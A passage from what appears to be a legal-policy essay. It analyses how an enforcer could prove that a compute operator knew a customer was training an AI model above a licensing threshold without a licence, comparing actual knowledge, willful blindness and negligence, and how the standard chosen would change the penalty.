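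| Support requests | The customer's engineers described a training run | They described a chatbot |
| Bonus plans | The person who closed an alert gained from it | The reviewer had no stake in the contract |
| Changes to log retention | Somebody shortened it after a warning | The policy was older than the customer |

When a document was received, and by whom, may matter as much as its contents. A capacity plan that describes a training cluster proves little about what a sales director knew if the director never received it. An alert that reached a compliance officer 12 days into the contract cannot show what the company knew when it signed. Operators should therefore keep important documents and records of who opened them and when.

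Missing records are harder to interpret. An enforcer will suspect an operator that has invoices for a $30 million customer but no messages about it, but the lack of messages alone does not prove what anyone at the operator believed.

### One file under three standards

Suppose the operator in the opening case left these records. The order form gives the purpose as "research and product development". The engineers' capacity plan describes "one training cluster" of 4,000 chips. On day 10 the billing system forecasts 8.64 million chip-hours and raises an alert about a possible training run above the threshold. An analyst closes the alert with the note "customer confirmed", although nobody has contacted the customer. On day 12 the sales director writes to a colleague: "Pretty sure they have no licence. Take the question off the renewal form."

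The customer had no licence and trained a model above the threshold. At the hearing, the sales director testifies that she thought the chips were running a chatbot, which needs no licence. If that is true, her message is much less damaging, because a customer running a chatbot would have no licence either. The enforcer therefore needs to find out whether she had read the capacity plan.

| Standard in the law | If she had read the plan | If she had not |
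|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Doubtful. She was "pretty sure", but nobody had told her | The operator is probably not liable |
| Willful blindness | The operator is probably liable | Probably not liable, even if the court adds the departments' knowledge together |
| Negligence | Liable | Liable |

If the law requires actual knowledge, the enforcer cannot point to a confession from the customer or a search of the licence register. A court might infer from the message that she knew, but a criminal jury could easily have a reasonable doubt.

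For willful blindness, the deleted question is the most important fact in the case. If she had read the plan, she knew that the job was training, thought it very likely that the customer had no licence, and removed the question that would have confirmed this. If she had not read it, the enforcer could try to combine the engineers' knowledge of the training with her belief about the licence. Even a court that accepted the Boston approach might refuse, because willful blindness also requires that someone deliberately avoided the truth, and she may have removed the question because she thought it irrelevant.

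The enforcer hardly needs her to prove negligence. A reasonable operator would have contacted a $30 million customer before closing an alert about it. The order form, the forecast and the closed alert are enough to prove that this operator did not, so the enforcer would win even if the company had lost every sales message.

The size of the penalty could also depend on the standard. On a $30 million contract, a willfully blind operator would pay $60 million if the penalty were twice the contract's value, roughly what Cadence paid in proportion to its sales. A careless operator that reported itself would pay $15 million if the penalty were half the value, as in Amazon's settlement, and would keep the other half of the rent. A licensing law could prevent that by also requiring the operator to forfeit the rent. Cadence's settlement is a precedent for combining forfeiture with other penalties.
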